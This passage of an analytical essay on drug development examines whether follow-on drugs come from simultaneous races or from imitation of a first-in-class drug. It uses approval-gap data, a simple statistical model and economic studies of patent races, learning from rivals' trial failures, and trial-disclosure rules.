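Comparing the rival's patent filing date with the first drug's is more revealing. In 2009, Tufts CSDD reported that about half of follow-on drugs had a patent filed before the first-in-class drug did. Without inside information, a company can't have copied a molecule that nobody had yet patented. Half is also the share one would expect if the order of filing had no bearing on the order of approval. Truncation could raise this share somewhat by removing rivals that filed late, but it can't explain why any rivals filed first.

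A patent is weaker evidence of when serious development began. A company may patent a molecule and leave it undeveloped until a rival's results make it look worthwhile. A patent on a large family of related molecules may also predate the decision to develop the one that reached the market.

First human trials avoid most of this uncertainty, because they cost money and require a specific drug. DiMasi and Paquette compared the dates of these trials and found that in the more recent classes, a substantial number of follow-on drugs had entered trials before the drug that beat them to the American market. In 2015, DiMasi noted that in the newer classes, development of the first-in-class drug had often started later than development of its rivals. The makers of follow-on drugs that entered trials first were not responding to the success of the first-in-class drug, but they could have been responding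 to some other drug, as Merck was to compactin.

*Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D* combined patent and development histories from five decades and concluded, as Gupta quotes it, that drug development can "often" be described as a race that begins before any drug in the class wins approval. This conclusion is more cautious than the 2015 announcement and fits the evidence better.

### What a short gap proves by itself

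A simpler argument is unaffected by the missing late starters. None of the 138 drugs that McNamee and colleagues studied went from first human trials to approval in less than four years. A second drug approved within four years of the first was therefore almost certainly in human trials when the first was approved.

In the 2004 list of approval dates, the second drug came this quickly in 2 of 11 classes from the 1970s, 12 of 15 from 1990–94 and 15 of 18 from 1995–98. Including the five late-1990s drugs whose possible rivals were still in trials lowers the last figure to 15 of 23, or 65%. As with the five-year count, the end date doesn't inflate these figures.

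The four-year limit comes from drugs approved between 2010 and 2014, and some drugs in the 1990s may have been developed faster. But a stricter limit of two years gives a similar pattern: 1 of 11 classes from the 1970s and 12 of 18 from 1995–98 fall within it. Developing a drug from scratch in under two years was not realistic in either decade.

These counts are minimums, since a rival already in trials could still take more than four years to win approval. For the 1970s, the development histories give a better figure, 36% of classes, because late starters had decades to appear in them. Among classes that attracted a rival, the share with one already in human trials therefore rose from about a third in the 1970s to at least 65% in the late 1990s. The increase is real but smaller than the one in the count of individual drugs, which rose from 17% or 27% to 96%.

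### Before approval, or before any sign of success

A company can start work before a rival's drug is approved but after the drug has shown signs of success. A drug typically spends eight years in human trials, and for much of that time other companies may know that it works in patients. The Tufts method counts a company that responded to those early results as a racer, as long as its own drug reached human trials before the approval.

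Ed Silverman, who wrote the Pharmalot article, raised a version of this objection. He argued that a company whose drug was only in phase I when the first drug won approval might still be trying to piggyback on it. Few drugs fit that description. In the 2005–11 classes, 90% of follow-on drugs had reached human trials or had an IND by then, and 83% had reached phase II, leaving only 7% in between. The objection applies to more drugs if the question is when companies began work, because a drug in phase III at the time of the first approval could have been started in response to a rival's early results.

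Companies had years to respond to promising statin research before the first statin was approved. A company that entered the field in 1982, after the study that revived confidence in statins, could have had its own statin in human trials by the time the FDA approved lovastatin in 1987. The Tufts data would not distinguish that company from Sankyo, which had started 11 years earlier, before there was any human evidence.

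Measuring from American approval makes the problem worse, because a drug could already be on sale elsewhere. A company that began testing a beta-blocker in 1966 would have started before the first American approval, but after doctors in the foreign market Kettler describes had begun prescribing one.

The shortest gaps offer some evidence that rivals started early. McNamee and colleagues found that first-in-class drugs took an average of 9.8 years from first human trials to approval, and follow-on drugs 8.9 years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If two drugs in a class spend about the same time in that process, a second drug approved one year after the first also entered trials about one year after it. The first drug would probably have produced few trial results by then, and the second company's laboratory work must have begun even earlier.

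This reasoning holds only on average. Development times vary widely, so a company could start several years behind and catch up. The study's follow-on drugs also came from different classes than its first-in-class drugs, so it did not compare direct rivals. When the approval gap is three or four years, the dates don't show whether the later company started on the basis of early science or waited for a rival's first results in patients.

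DiMasi's explanation is that the science leads companies to the same area at about the same time. The publication data partly fit this. McNamee and colleagues estimated when research on each target had matured, meaning that the rapid growth in publications had slowed. Most first-in-class drugs (35 of 53) and most follow-on drugs (37 of 49) entered human trials after that point. But a promising drug can itself prompt many publications about its target, so a mature literature may include the results from which rivals learned that the target was worth pursuing.

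Even companies that start at the same time may not be racing to be first. Industry managers told DiMasi and Paquette that, under pressure to contain costs, companies were increasingly trying to develop the best drug in a class and cared less about reaching the market first. Such a company might be content to let a rival go ahead and learn from its trials. It would still count as a racer, because its development dates would overlap with the rival's.

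### Are follow-on drugs worth having?

The economist Aidan Hollis criticized the 2004 paper in the same journal a year later, and DiMasi and Paquette replied. Much of their dispute was about whether follow-on drugs are worth what they cost. Hollis cited Lichtenberg's finding that drugs with a priority rating from the FDA lengthened people's lives, while drugs with a standard rating had no detectable effect on lifespan. The two kinds typically sold at similar prices. Hollis also doubted that follow-on drugs are valuable because they lower prices before patents expire. He asked why governments grant patents at all if low prices are so desirable at that stage.

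Hollis proposed that regulators approve a drug in an existing class only if it is clinically better than what patients already have. He recognized that comparing it with every drug in a crowded class would be very expensive, so he suggested comparing it with at most the two most similar treatments.

DiMasi and Paquette replied that such comparisons would often produce no clear winner, because one drug may work better while the other has fewer side effects. They also pointed out that the first drug in a class is not always the safest choice. In a study by Mary Olson, novel drugs drew about 60% more reports of serious adverse reactions than the average new drug. They argued that, since any one drug may fail, having more companies work on an unproven class raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

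The evidence on price is mixed. In their original paper, DiMasi and Paquette reported that 16 of 20 follow-on drugs launched between 1995 and 1999 cost less than the price leader in their class, and that the average discount was 26%. Gupta cites other studies in which follow-on drugs did not compete with the first drug on price until there were several.

Hollis could be right that many follow-on drugs add little, even if every one of them was in human trials before the first approval. Several companies racing to make nearly the same drug can waste as much money as several companies copying a success. The development histories undermine the common criticism that companies wait for a drug to make money and then copy it, but they cannot show that the extra drugs were worth developing.

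Timing does matter for Hollis's proposed rule, which DiMasi and Paquette argued would force companies to hit a moving target. A company might plan its trials for a class with no approved drugs, then learn halfway through that a rival had won approval and that it now had to prove its own drug was better. This could happen more than once. Large comparisons are also slow and expensive; they cited a trial of several types of blood pressure drug that took eight years and cost about $125 million. In their reply, they added that companies try to predict how long development will take, but early projections are often too short.

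The argument is strongest for companies that cannot tell whether they will finish first, and the 2009 patent comparison suggests there are many of them. It is much weaker for roughly one-third of the follow-on drugs in the 1998–2011 classes. Those drugs entered human trials after the first approval, so their makers already knew which drug they would have to beat.

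## What a simple model predicts for races and for imitation

In most of the newer drug classes, rivals were already testing their drugs in people when the first one won approval, but we can't tell from the dates why they started. Some may have begun at the same time as the leader, and others after seeing its first results in patients. We can use simple arithmetic to estimate how long a gap each would tend to produce.

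### The two parts of a gap

An approval gap is the sum of two quantities:

gap = (how much later the rival starts) + (how much longer its development takes)

The second quantity is negative if the rival works faster than the leader did. Suppose for now that every drug takes ten years from the start of research to approval, so this quantity is zero. A rival that starts when the leader is approved arrives ten years behind. If the leader gets its first human data six years before approval, a rival that starts then arrives four years behind. A rival that starts on the same day as the leader also finishes on the same day, unless one is luckier.

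Ten years is close to the median gap for classes that opened in the 1970s, so those gaps are about as long as imitation would produce. However, some of the rivals had started before the first approval.

Whether a one-year gap could be the result of imitation depends on how long development takes. In *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, de Jong, Hermans and colleagues (2024) found a median of 7.3 years from the first human trial to European approval, across 81 drugs and vaccines. For COVID-19 products the median was 1.3 years. A company could in principle have waited for a rival's COVID-19 vaccine to succeed, then started its own trials and arrived little more than a year later. If development takes ten years, a company that arrives one year after its rival almost certainly started before the rival succeeded.

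### When everyone starts together

Companies that start together will still finish at different times. Suppose their development times vary independently around ten years, following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of two years. About two-thirds of companies would then take between eight and 12 years. The table gives the expected results, counting the leader among the companies and assuming that all of them succeed:

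| Companies in the race | First approval (years from start) | Second approval (years from start) | Expected gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 0.9 |

(The gap for two companies is 2.26 years before rounding.)

The gap between the first and second approvals shrinks as more companies join, even though none of them copies another. With two companies, the second approval comes when the slower one finishes. With ten, it comes from the fastest of the other nine, which is likely to be almost as lucky as the winner. Most of the effect comes from the first few extra companies, and going from ten to twenty shortens the gap by only about two months.

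Growth in the number of companies can't explain the whole fall in the gap since the 1970s, because even two companies that start together would almost never finish ten years apart (the chance is under 0.1%). Something else, such as late starts or slow approvals, must have delayed the second drugs of that decade. The model reproduces the short gaps of the late 1990s more easily. If five companies start together, a little over half of the gaps will be 1.2 years or less, which was the median for 1995–98. If a single rival starts four years after the leader, only about one gap in eight will be that short.

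A standard deviation of two years may be too small. Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, measured the time from IND to approval for 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. Drugs in the FDA's programs to speed up treatments for serious conditions took a median of 7.0 years, with the middle half taking between 4.8 and 9.0. The rest took a median of 8.3 years, with the middle half between 6.5 and 11.4. If the times were normally distributed, those ranges would imply standard deviations of about 3.1 and 3.6 years. Infectious disease products varied even more, with the middle half taking between 4.4 and 12.3 years.

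The expected gap grows in proportion to the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 3.5 years, the gap would be 3.9 years with two companies, 2.3 with five and 1.9 with ten. However, these studies mix very different kinds of drugs, and some of the variation is common to a whole class. If every drug for a certain disease needs a long trial, all the companies finish later and the gap between them stays the same. Only variation between companies in the same class affects the gap. For that variation to have a standard deviation of two years, shared factors would have to account for roughly 60% to 70% of the variance implied by Wong and colleagues' ranges. That is possible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

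When two companies start together, they finish more than four years apart 16% of the time if the standard deviation is two years, and 42% of the time if it is 3.5 years. A four-year gap is therefore weak evidence that the company that finished second started late. A company that starts four years behind would still finish first 8% of the time with the smaller standard deviation and 21% of the time with the larger one.

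### What a follower gains from the leader's work

Knowledge can shorten the gap further by speeding up the rival's development. The leader's published trials may show which dose works, which patients benefit and which side effects to watch for. For example, companies that knew why compactin had failed in rats could test their own statins in other animals from the start and skip the two years Sankyo spent finding out.

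McNamee and colleagues offer a rough idea of how much time knowledge might save. Drugs that entered human trials after research on their target had matured took an average of 8.5 years to win approval, compared with 11.5 years for drugs that entered earlier. If a follower started four years after the leader and saved all three of those years as a result, it would arrive only one year behind.

That is probably too generous. No drug in the study won approval before research on its target had matured, so any drug that entered trials long before then was bound to take a long time to develop. Leaders benefited from mature research too. Among drugs that entered trials after the research had matured, first-in-class drugs took 8.7 years and follow-on drugs 8.3. A follower that starts a few years after the leader will often have much the same published science.

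Regulation can widen the gap. If the leader qualifies for an expedited program and the follower doesn't, the gap would grow by about 1.3 years, based on the medians Wong and colleagues report. The true effect could be larger or smaller, since drugs in these programs differ from other drugs in many ways.

### How many rivals succeed

So far every company has succeeded, whereas most drug candidates fail. In their reply to Hollis, DiMasi and Paquette gave a formula for the chance that at least one company in a race produces an acceptable drug. If *N* companies each fail with probability *q*, and their failures are independent, the chance is

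1 − *q*^*N*

If *N* companies each fail independently with probability *q*, the chance that they all fail is *q*ᴺ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − *q*ᴺ. DiMasi and Paquette acknowledged that this formula doesn't determine how many companies would be best for society, but they expected the answer to generally be more than one.

The assumption of independence is doubtful when all the companies work on the same target. One company's molecule may be toxic while another's is safe, and those failures are roughly independent. But if acting on the target doesn't treat the disease, every drug will fail, as appears to have happened with a group of cancer drugs that act on a protein called TIGIT. If *p* is the probability that the target is right, and *q* is now each company's chance of failing even with the right target, the formula becomes

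*p*(1 − *q*^*N*)

Take *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.9. A single company then has a 5% chance of success, because the target has to be right and its own drug has to work. The table compares this with a race in which each company also has a 5% chance but failures are independent:

| Companies | At least one success, independent failures | At least one success, shared target risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
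| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 50 | 92% | just under 50% |

The shared risk makes little difference when there are few companies, but it matters more as others join, and no number of companies can raise the chance of success above 50%. DiMasi and Paquette's argument that extra companies protect against failure is therefore strongest for a validated target, where most of the remaining risk lies in the individual drugs. When a target is unproven, spending money on a different target may do more good than funding an eleventh drug for the same one.

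Failure also affects the approval gap, because the gap is measured only between drugs that succeed. Suppose the target is right and ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of success. At least one succeeds 65% of the time, and exactly one succeeds 39% of the time. So when a first drug reaches the market, 59% of the time none of the other nine companies succeeds. A drug can therefore be alone in its class even after a crowded race. FDA researchers found that almost two-thirds of first-in-class drugs had no follow-on, but the similarity to 59% means little, because with 20 companies the model's figure would be 31%.

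When a second drug succeeds, the expected gap is about 2.1 years at the original two-year standard deviation, instead of the 1.1 years in the earlier table. The gap is longer because usually only two of the ten companies finish.

### Why a small lead might end a race

The arithmetic takes starting dates as given. Economists have studied when a company should enter a race, and the older models suggest that many rivals should stay out.

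*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms competing for a single patent, one of which starts slightly earlier. Research costs money at a steady rate, and a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with its accumulated experience. The patent is valuable enough for one firm to profit from pursuing it alone, but not for both to expect a profit if they compete until one makes the discovery.

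As long as both firms keep working, the early one always has more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival. The late firm would still expect a loss at that point and would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the late one drops out at once, however small the lead, even though it would have had some chance of winning by luck.

Drug companies don't behave like this, since several often stay in the race for years. Fudenberg and colleagues show that competition can survive if the firm behind has a way to overtake the leader. For example, when research has stages, a firm with less experience may by luck finish the first stage before its rival, which puts it ahead and may drive the rival out.

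In another version of the model, firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay. A firm can advance one step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost. A firm one step behind sometimes tries to catch up, because it may succeed before the leader notices, but a firm two steps behind gives up.

Both conditions fit drug development. Companies keep much of their laboratory work secret, and a leader can drop out suddenly, as Sankyo did when it abandoned compactin. The winner also takes less of the prize than in the model, because the runner-up can patent and sell its own molecule.

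### Fear of being beaten

*Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) places the delay in the research itself. Investors arrive one after another, and each has a single chance to invest in an innovation that may not be feasible. They can see what everyone before them invested, but each project takes a fixed time to produce a result. The first investor to succeed takes the whole prize.

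An investor can fail to profit because the innovation is impossible, or because an earlier project, still awaiting its result, turns out to have won. The attractiveness of investing combines these risks:

attractiveness = *p* × *e*^(−*λK*)

Here *p* is the current probability that the innovation is feasible, *K* is the total investment still awaiting results, and *λ* is the rate at which investment produces successes if the innovation is feasible. The second term is the chance that none of the pending projects will succeed. Investors don't invest when attractiveness falls below a cutoff that depends on costs and on how long they must wait for the prize.

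If results came at once, investors would invest fully until repeated failure made them too pessimistic, then stop for good. With a long delay, they invest in bursts. In one of the paper's numerical examples, *p* starts at 40% and the cutoff is about 29%. Investors invest fully for the first 48% of the delay. By then, so many projects are pending that the attractiveness of investing has fallen to the cutoff, and investment stops until the first results arrive. If those are failures, the risk of being beaten falls and investment resumes at about 40% of its earlier rate, even though everyone is now more pessimistic.

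If the delay were eight years, about the time a drug spends in human trials, companies would enter for nearly four years and then stay away for a little over four. The parameters are only illustrative, but a group of companies could start close together in this way without any of them having seen a success. The bursts become sharper when investors can choose when to start. They then all start in batches, one full delay apart, and competition reduces their expected profit to zero. Longer delays and higher costs make the pauses take up more of the time, while greater initial optimism shortens or removes them.

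The pauses depend on some assumptions. When each additional dollar invested at the same moment costs more than the last, investment still rises and falls for some lengths of delay, but it never stops completely. Klein and colleagues also note that their winner-takes-all rule suits innovations that replace an older technology better than discoveries that open a field for others. Imitation can't occur in the basic model because the first success ends the game, whereas in drug development a first success can be the best reason for others to start.

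### The value of waiting

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, analyzes a race in which firms don't know how hard the problem is. When one firm completes an intermediate stage, the other is further behind and less likely to win, but it also learns that the project may be easier than it thought. If the second effect is large enough, the rival's success encourages the other firm.

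With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.9, the success formula gives a 5% chance of success to a company that starts before anyone knows whether the target is right. Once a rival's drug shows that the target is right, a new entrant's chance doubles to 10%. Failures are less informative, because most drugs fail even when the target is right. One failure lowers the probability that the target is right from 50% to 47%, and ten failures in a row lower it to 26%. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) describes the same gradual loss of confidence in a race where no one has succeeded yet, and firms respond by cutting their research and possibly leaving.

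A firm can also benefit from waiting for reasons unrelated to a rival's results. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999), two firms can start research on the same patentable discovery, and the patent's value rises and falls over time. A firm that waits may avoid spending money on a patent that loses its value, but if it waits too long, its rival may get the patent.

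Which consideration matters more depends on how uncertain the patent's value is. In an example with moderate uncertainty, a firm without a competitor would start when the patent was worth 5.2 times the set-up cost. With two firms, fear of losing makes one start at 3.5 times, and the other follows at 5.25. When the uncertainty doubles, a lone firm would start at 8.1 times, but two firms can do better by both waiting until 10.6. They wait because each knows that if it starts, the other will follow at once and the expensive part of the race will begin. The firms would then start at nearly the same time, and their efforts would look independent to a historian even though each had timed its start by watching the other.

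A drug company that waits mainly loses time on the market before generics of the leader's drug arrive. Effective patent life averages 11 or 12 years, so a rival that starts when the leader's drug is approved and arrives ten years later has only one or two years left. Doubling its chance of success can't make up for that. A rival that starts at the first human data and arrives four years after the leader still has seven or eight years, or about 65% of the time it would have had by arriving with the leader.

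Waiting for those data is therefore worthwhile if they raise the probability that the target is right from 50% to at least about 77% (50% divided by 0.65). This calculation ignores the advantages of being first and the money a company saves by staying out when the data are bad. Early trials often can't justify that much confidence, but a clear result in patients might.

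## What statistical studies say about why rivals move together

Companies that start work on the same target at about the same time may be reacting to one another or to the same scientific findings. Trial and approval dates look alike in both cases, so economists have searched for situations where the two explanations predict different behavior. If companies are reacting to one another, a rival's extra spending or failed trial should change what they do next. If they are all reacting to the same science, their spending should rise and fall together, but the correlation should disappear once researchers account for how promising the science was at the time.

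### Whether research budgets move together

In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) used internal records from ten major drug companies, covering more than 17 years. The records showed spending on each research program, so Cockburn and Henderson could compare what different companies spent on the same kind of research. Total research budgets would have been much less useful because they mix many unrelated projects.

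They were testing a worry from economic theory. If the winner of a race takes everything, each company may spend more because its rivals do, until they all spend too much. In that case, when one company's spending on a program rises, its rivals' spending should rise too.

Cockburn and Henderson found little sign of this. Spending levels on the same program were only very weakly correlated across companies, and that correlation did not hold up once they added measures of technological opportunity. Changes in spending were not correlated across companies, and neither was a measure of unexpected changes that they call "news". Spending on a program depended heavily on what the same company had spent on it before, and some companies consistently spent more than others. They take this to mean that research programs are costly to expand or cut quickly, and that companies differ in ways the data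 do not capture.

They concluded that drug companies do not simply match each other's spending, and that the most wasteful kinds of race in the theory probably describe the industry poorly. They did not rule out strategic behavior. Under the theory, a company could respond to a rival's progress by spending more, quitting or waiting, and if companies responded differently, the average response could be close to zero.

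The results also fit poorly with the idea that shared science leads companies to move together. If new findings drew every company to the same program at once, spending levels should have moved together strongly before any adjustment for opportunity, but they barely did. One possible reason is that a program's budget can stay level while its scientists switch targets, so a budget study would miss several companies turning to the same enzyme in the same year.

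The data cover drug discovery but not trials, and Cockburn and Henderson warn that competition may work differently in the two stages. The period is still useful, because drugs take so long to develop that much of the research behind those of the late 1990s took place in the 1980s, which the data probably cover.

Cockburn and Henderson also found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals' research was too. In a winner-takes-all race, a company should do worse when its rivals do well, because each discovery by a rival uses up an opportunity. They interpret the pattern as knowledge spilling over from one company to another. *Scale, Scope and Spillovers*, by the same two economists, again concludes that spillovers between companies may do a lot to raise productivity. But a university breakthrough that made a whole field easier could also raise every company's output together,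 even if the companies learned nothing from each other.

### What companies do when a rival's drug fails

A failed trial is easier to study than a budget because the news usually comes out on a known date. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects that were in phase II trials at some point between 1997 and 2014. A project is one drug for one disease, so a drug tested against two diseases counts twice. Krieger treated two projects as sharing a technology if their drugs had the same effect on the same target, such as blocking the same enzyme.

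Krieger compared how often companies dropped projects in the six months after a rival's failure with how often they dropped projects that had no such recent news. The two sets of projects were for the same group of diseases and had spent the same time in phase II.

| Rival's failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | +109% |
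| Different disease, same technology | +17% |
| Same disease, different technology | −5%, which could easily be chance |

A rival's failure leaves more of the market for everyone else, which ought to make companies more willing to continue. When the failed drug used the same technology as a company's own, the bad news about that technology outweighed this benefit. But in diseases with few competing projects, companies were more likely to continue after a drug that used a different technology failed.

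The 109% increase was from a low base, as companies dropped an average of 1.2% of projects per quarter. At that rate, about 2.4% of projects would end over six months, and a 109% increase would raise that to about 5%. So the great majority of companies continued for at least the next six months. Krieger estimates that without this kind of learning, companies would have run phase II trials for another 1,683 project-quarters, or 3.7% more, at a cost of over $2 billion.

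Companies sometimes say that they stopped a trial because a rival's drug failed. In spring 2018, Incyte announced that epacadostat, a cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited the failure of a competitor's trial. Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of an IDO drug that it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

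Two companies may also drop their drugs at about the same time because the shared target is wrong, without either reacting to the other. Krieger checked for this and found that companies were not already dropping projects at a higher rate in the nine months before the rival's announcement. For drugs that shared a disease and technology, the rate rose only in the six months afterwards. Companies with a drug in phase III also showed no response when a rival failed in phase II, which makes sense if they already had better evidence from their own trials.

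Krieger still has to assume that little else affected both projects at the same time. That is plausible for drugs in phase II, since the basic science behind them is usually many years old by then. It would be much less plausible at the start of research, when every company can read the same new publication in the same week.

The study is therefore good evidence that companies watch each other when deciding when to drop projects, but only one of its results bears on why they gather around the same target. Companies were 24% more likely to drop a project at any given point in phase II if more than five rival projects used the same technology. Krieger's explanation is that a company can justify testing a riskier drug when rivals are testing similar ones, because it can learn early from their failures when to stop. That would give companies a reason to choose a crowded field even though they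 would have to share the market. However, companies in crowded fields may also drop promising drugs because they have fallen too far behind, which would produce a similar figure.

### What makes a company go ahead

A rival's project can discourage a company, because the market may become crowded, or encourage it, because the project suggests that a medical problem has a solution. *Rival Signals and Project Selection* (2023) treats these as separate signals and examines which projects the 15 largest drug companies selected between 1999 and 2016. It hypothesizes that the two signals have opposite effects and that their timing matters. The analysis also accounts for whether a company licensed the drug from another firm, because companies probably expect to develop licensed drugs more often, according to the paper's online appendix.

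If the hypothesis is right, a study that only counts rivals will tend to find a weak effect, because attraction and deterrence partly cancel out. A study that correlates budgets could have the same problem, which is another reason to be careful with the weak correlations among the ten companies.

Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, estimated both effects on decisions to begin phase II. They distinguished drugs with a similar mechanism of action, meaning that they work in the body in the same way, from drugs in the same broader therapeutic group. The table shows how the probability of starting a phase II trial changed when the number of recent successes or failures rose by one standard deviation:

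| Results of other phase II trials | Drugs with a similar mechanism | Drugs in the same therapeutic group |
|---|---|---|
| More successes | +1.65 percentage points | −1.08 percentage points |
| More failures | −1.17 percentage points | +1.86 percentage points |

So a success attracts companies with a similar drug and deters companies that would compete for the same patients with a different drug. A failure has the reverse effects.

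The deterrent effect is about as large as the learning effect here, whereas Krieger found that losing a market competitor usually made little difference. The two results are compatible because a company that has not started phase II can still put its money into another disease, while one already in phase II has paid part of the cost and may do best to finish the trial regardless of its competitors.

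A company ready to begin phase II has already invented its drug and normally tested it for safety in people. Another company's good result may then persuade it to continue developing a drug it had started before that result. So some of the rivals that the Tufts researchers found far along when the first drug was approved may have been in late trials only because somebody else's drug had looked good in earlier ones.

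### When companies have to publish more

Rivals can learn only from results they can see, and companies have often kept failures to themselves. American law has required companies to disclose the results of some trials since 2007, but enforcement was weak. In 2017 a new FDA rule broadened and clarified the requirement. Cunningham and colleagues compared phase II trials before and after:

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
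|---|---|---|
| Results reported within 24 months, all completed trials | 68% | 78% |
| Successful trials | 85% | 92% |
| Unsuccessful trials | 60% | 75% |
| Median time to complete a trial | about 700 days | about 900 days |

The first three rows show that the rule had the effect the FDA wanted. Reporting rose most for unsuccessful trials, whose results could keep a rival from repeating a mistake. Companies also have reasons to time their disclosures. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kao, who found that companies withhold trial results after a competitor's drug wins approval.

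The change in the last row was unintended. Trials took over six months longer, and companies paused for longer between them. Before the rule, companies followed nearly 70% of phase I trials with a second trial within a year, but afterwards they did so for less than 50%. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had fewer than four active sites on average, compared with about eight before the rule.

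Cunningham and colleagues think that companies slowed down to learn from their rivals, as theories of waiting predict. A simple before-and-after comparison can't establish this, because other things changed too. New international guidelines on running trials arrived at about the same time, although Cunningham and colleagues consider them too minor to explain the slowdown. The COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted many trials from 2020, possibly including some that began in 2018 or 2019.

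Companies were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported their results, but only from 2017 onwards, when companies could expect those results to appear. This finding is more specific, which makes it harder to explain away. Krieger, whose data end in 2014, had assumed that companies do not wait for rivals, since waiting uses up patent time, and found that late entrants responded to failures much as early ones did. Waiting may have become worthwhile only when companies could count on seeing rivals' results.

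More openness can therefore shrink the approval gap, if published results help a follower avoid mistakes, or widen it, if they persuade the follower to wait for the leader's results. If every company slows down by the same six months, all the approvals come later and the gap stays the same.

### What later drugs owe to earlier ones

Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, looked for signs of learning in the drugs themselves. They studied 17,630 drug candidates that companies had investigated in the United States, of which 7,938 entered human trials. All were small molecules, the kind that chemists can compare by structure. A standard measure scores the similarity of two molecules from 0, if they share no chemical substructures, to 1, if they are identical. The novelty of a drug is then

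novelty = 1 − (similarity to the closest earlier drug)

where the earlier drugs are those that had already entered human trials.

They call a later drug a successor if its similarity score with an earlier one is above 0.75 and its maker began animal or laboratory testing only after the earlier drug had entered phase I. If a successor resembles several earlier drugs, they credit it only to the oldest.

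Frankel and colleagues compared drugs from the same period for the same disease and found that more novel drugs had more successors. A drug that was one standard deviation more novel had 0.10 more successors, a 29% increase on the average of 0.35. Its successors earned about $2.2 million a year more, a 32% increase.

Drugs that followed failed ones earned a large share of the successors' revenue. An approved drug's successors earned almost $30 million a year on average, compared with about $6 million for an unapproved drug's successors. But unapproved drugs are so much more common that their successors together earned over $16 billion a year, compared with about $10 billion for the successors of approved drugs. (Some of the unapproved drugs hadn't failed but were still in development.) Sankyo, for example, abandoned compactin, and Merck made a fortune from a closely related drug.

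Companies also learn from products that never succeed, so a company can draw heavily on a rival's work and still have its own drug in trials before anyone wins approval. This matters when judging whether rivals move together because they imitate each other or because they are racing.

The study can't show how many rivals learned in this way and how many worked independently. By design, its definition excludes drugs that began before the earlier drug had entered human trials, which are the most likely to have been in a race with it. It also excludes drugs that act on the same target but have a very different structure. Even among the drugs it includes, similar structures don't prove that one company learned from another, because both may have started from the same published chemistry.

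Frankel and colleagues also found that companies were choosier about novel drugs in disease areas where competitors did a lot of research. Fewer novel drugs entered trials there, and those that won approval earned more, as one would expect if companies had advanced only the most promising ones. They suggest that a company has less reason to explore when rivals will collect much of the benefit. If so, companies may develop fewer novel drugs when rivals can follow easily.

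### Why the gap shrank over time

These studies show that companies responded to each other's results in recent decades. To explain the shrinking gap, they would also have to show that companies did so more in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and they don't. Kettler lists several pressures that push companies to develop new drugs, including prices, competition from generics and other patented drugs, scientific discoveries and strict regulation, but doesn't test whether they shrank the gap. Most of the proposed causes remain untested.

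The main exception is a study of other products, *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001). The wait for a first competitor fell from almost 33 years to 3.4 by 1967–86. Agarwal and Gort attribute most of this fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between companies, which reduced the first company's cost advantage. Growing markets also shortened the wait.

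A fall this widespread can't be due only to changes in drug science or drug law. But the gap shrank later for drugs. When the average for other innovations was down to 3.4 years, the mean gap was still 8.2 years for American drug classes that opened in the 1970s and 5.9 years for those that opened in the early 1980s. Something particular to drugs seems to have delayed rivals. Slow FDA approvals are one possible cause, in which case faster approvals would explain part of the later fall in the gap for drugs.

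**Faster spread of science.** Agarwal and Gort have tested this explanation across industries, but nobody seems to have tested it for drug gaps over time. The long delay between discovery and use makes it less convincing for drugs. McNamee and colleagues cite an earlier study of 21 important drugs approved between 1965 and 1992, which found that the drugs reached the market an average of 25 years after the key scientific discovery. Even if a paper took an extra year or two to reach a rival in the 1970s, the rival still had ample time to read it before the first drug was ready. Faster spread of unpublished knowledge, such as trial results and the skills of experienced staff, could have mattered more.

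Companies once found many drugs by testing large numbers of substances for a useful effect, often without knowing how they worked. Increasingly, they choose a target first and look for a molecule that acts on it. Once the target is public, any company can set up a laboratory test and start searching without waiting for the leader's molecule. This could bring rivals' starting dates much closer together.

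Starting from a known target was common by the end of the period. Of the 138 drugs that McNamee and colleagues studied, companies had found only 34 by screening for effects. Another 64 came from work on a known target, and the remaining 40 were biologics, such as antibodies, which companies discover in much the same way. But these drugs won approval between 2010 and 2014, so we can't tell from them when the change happened. A direct test would compare approval gaps in classes that began with each method during the same years, but neither McNamee and colleagues nor the Tufts researchers report one. A known target also didn't guarantee a short gap. Endo was aiming at a known enzyme in 1971 when he looked for the first statin, and the first two statin approvals were still over four years apart.

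**Shorter trials on mature targets.** In the same data, drugs got through trials and review about three years faster once research on their target had matured (8.5 years versus 11.5). The difference was 2.4 years for chemically made drugs with a known target (7.8 versus 10.2) and 3.1 years for biologics (9.3 versus 12.4). It was similar for drugs found by screening, but there were only 15 of them, so it could be due to chance.

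If trials get three years shorter for both the leader and the follower, the gap between them doesn't change. Even if the gap shrank in proportion to the length of trials, a fall in that length from 11.5 years to 8.5 would cut the gap from 10.2 years in the 1970s to about 7.5, still far above the 1.2 years of the late 1990s.

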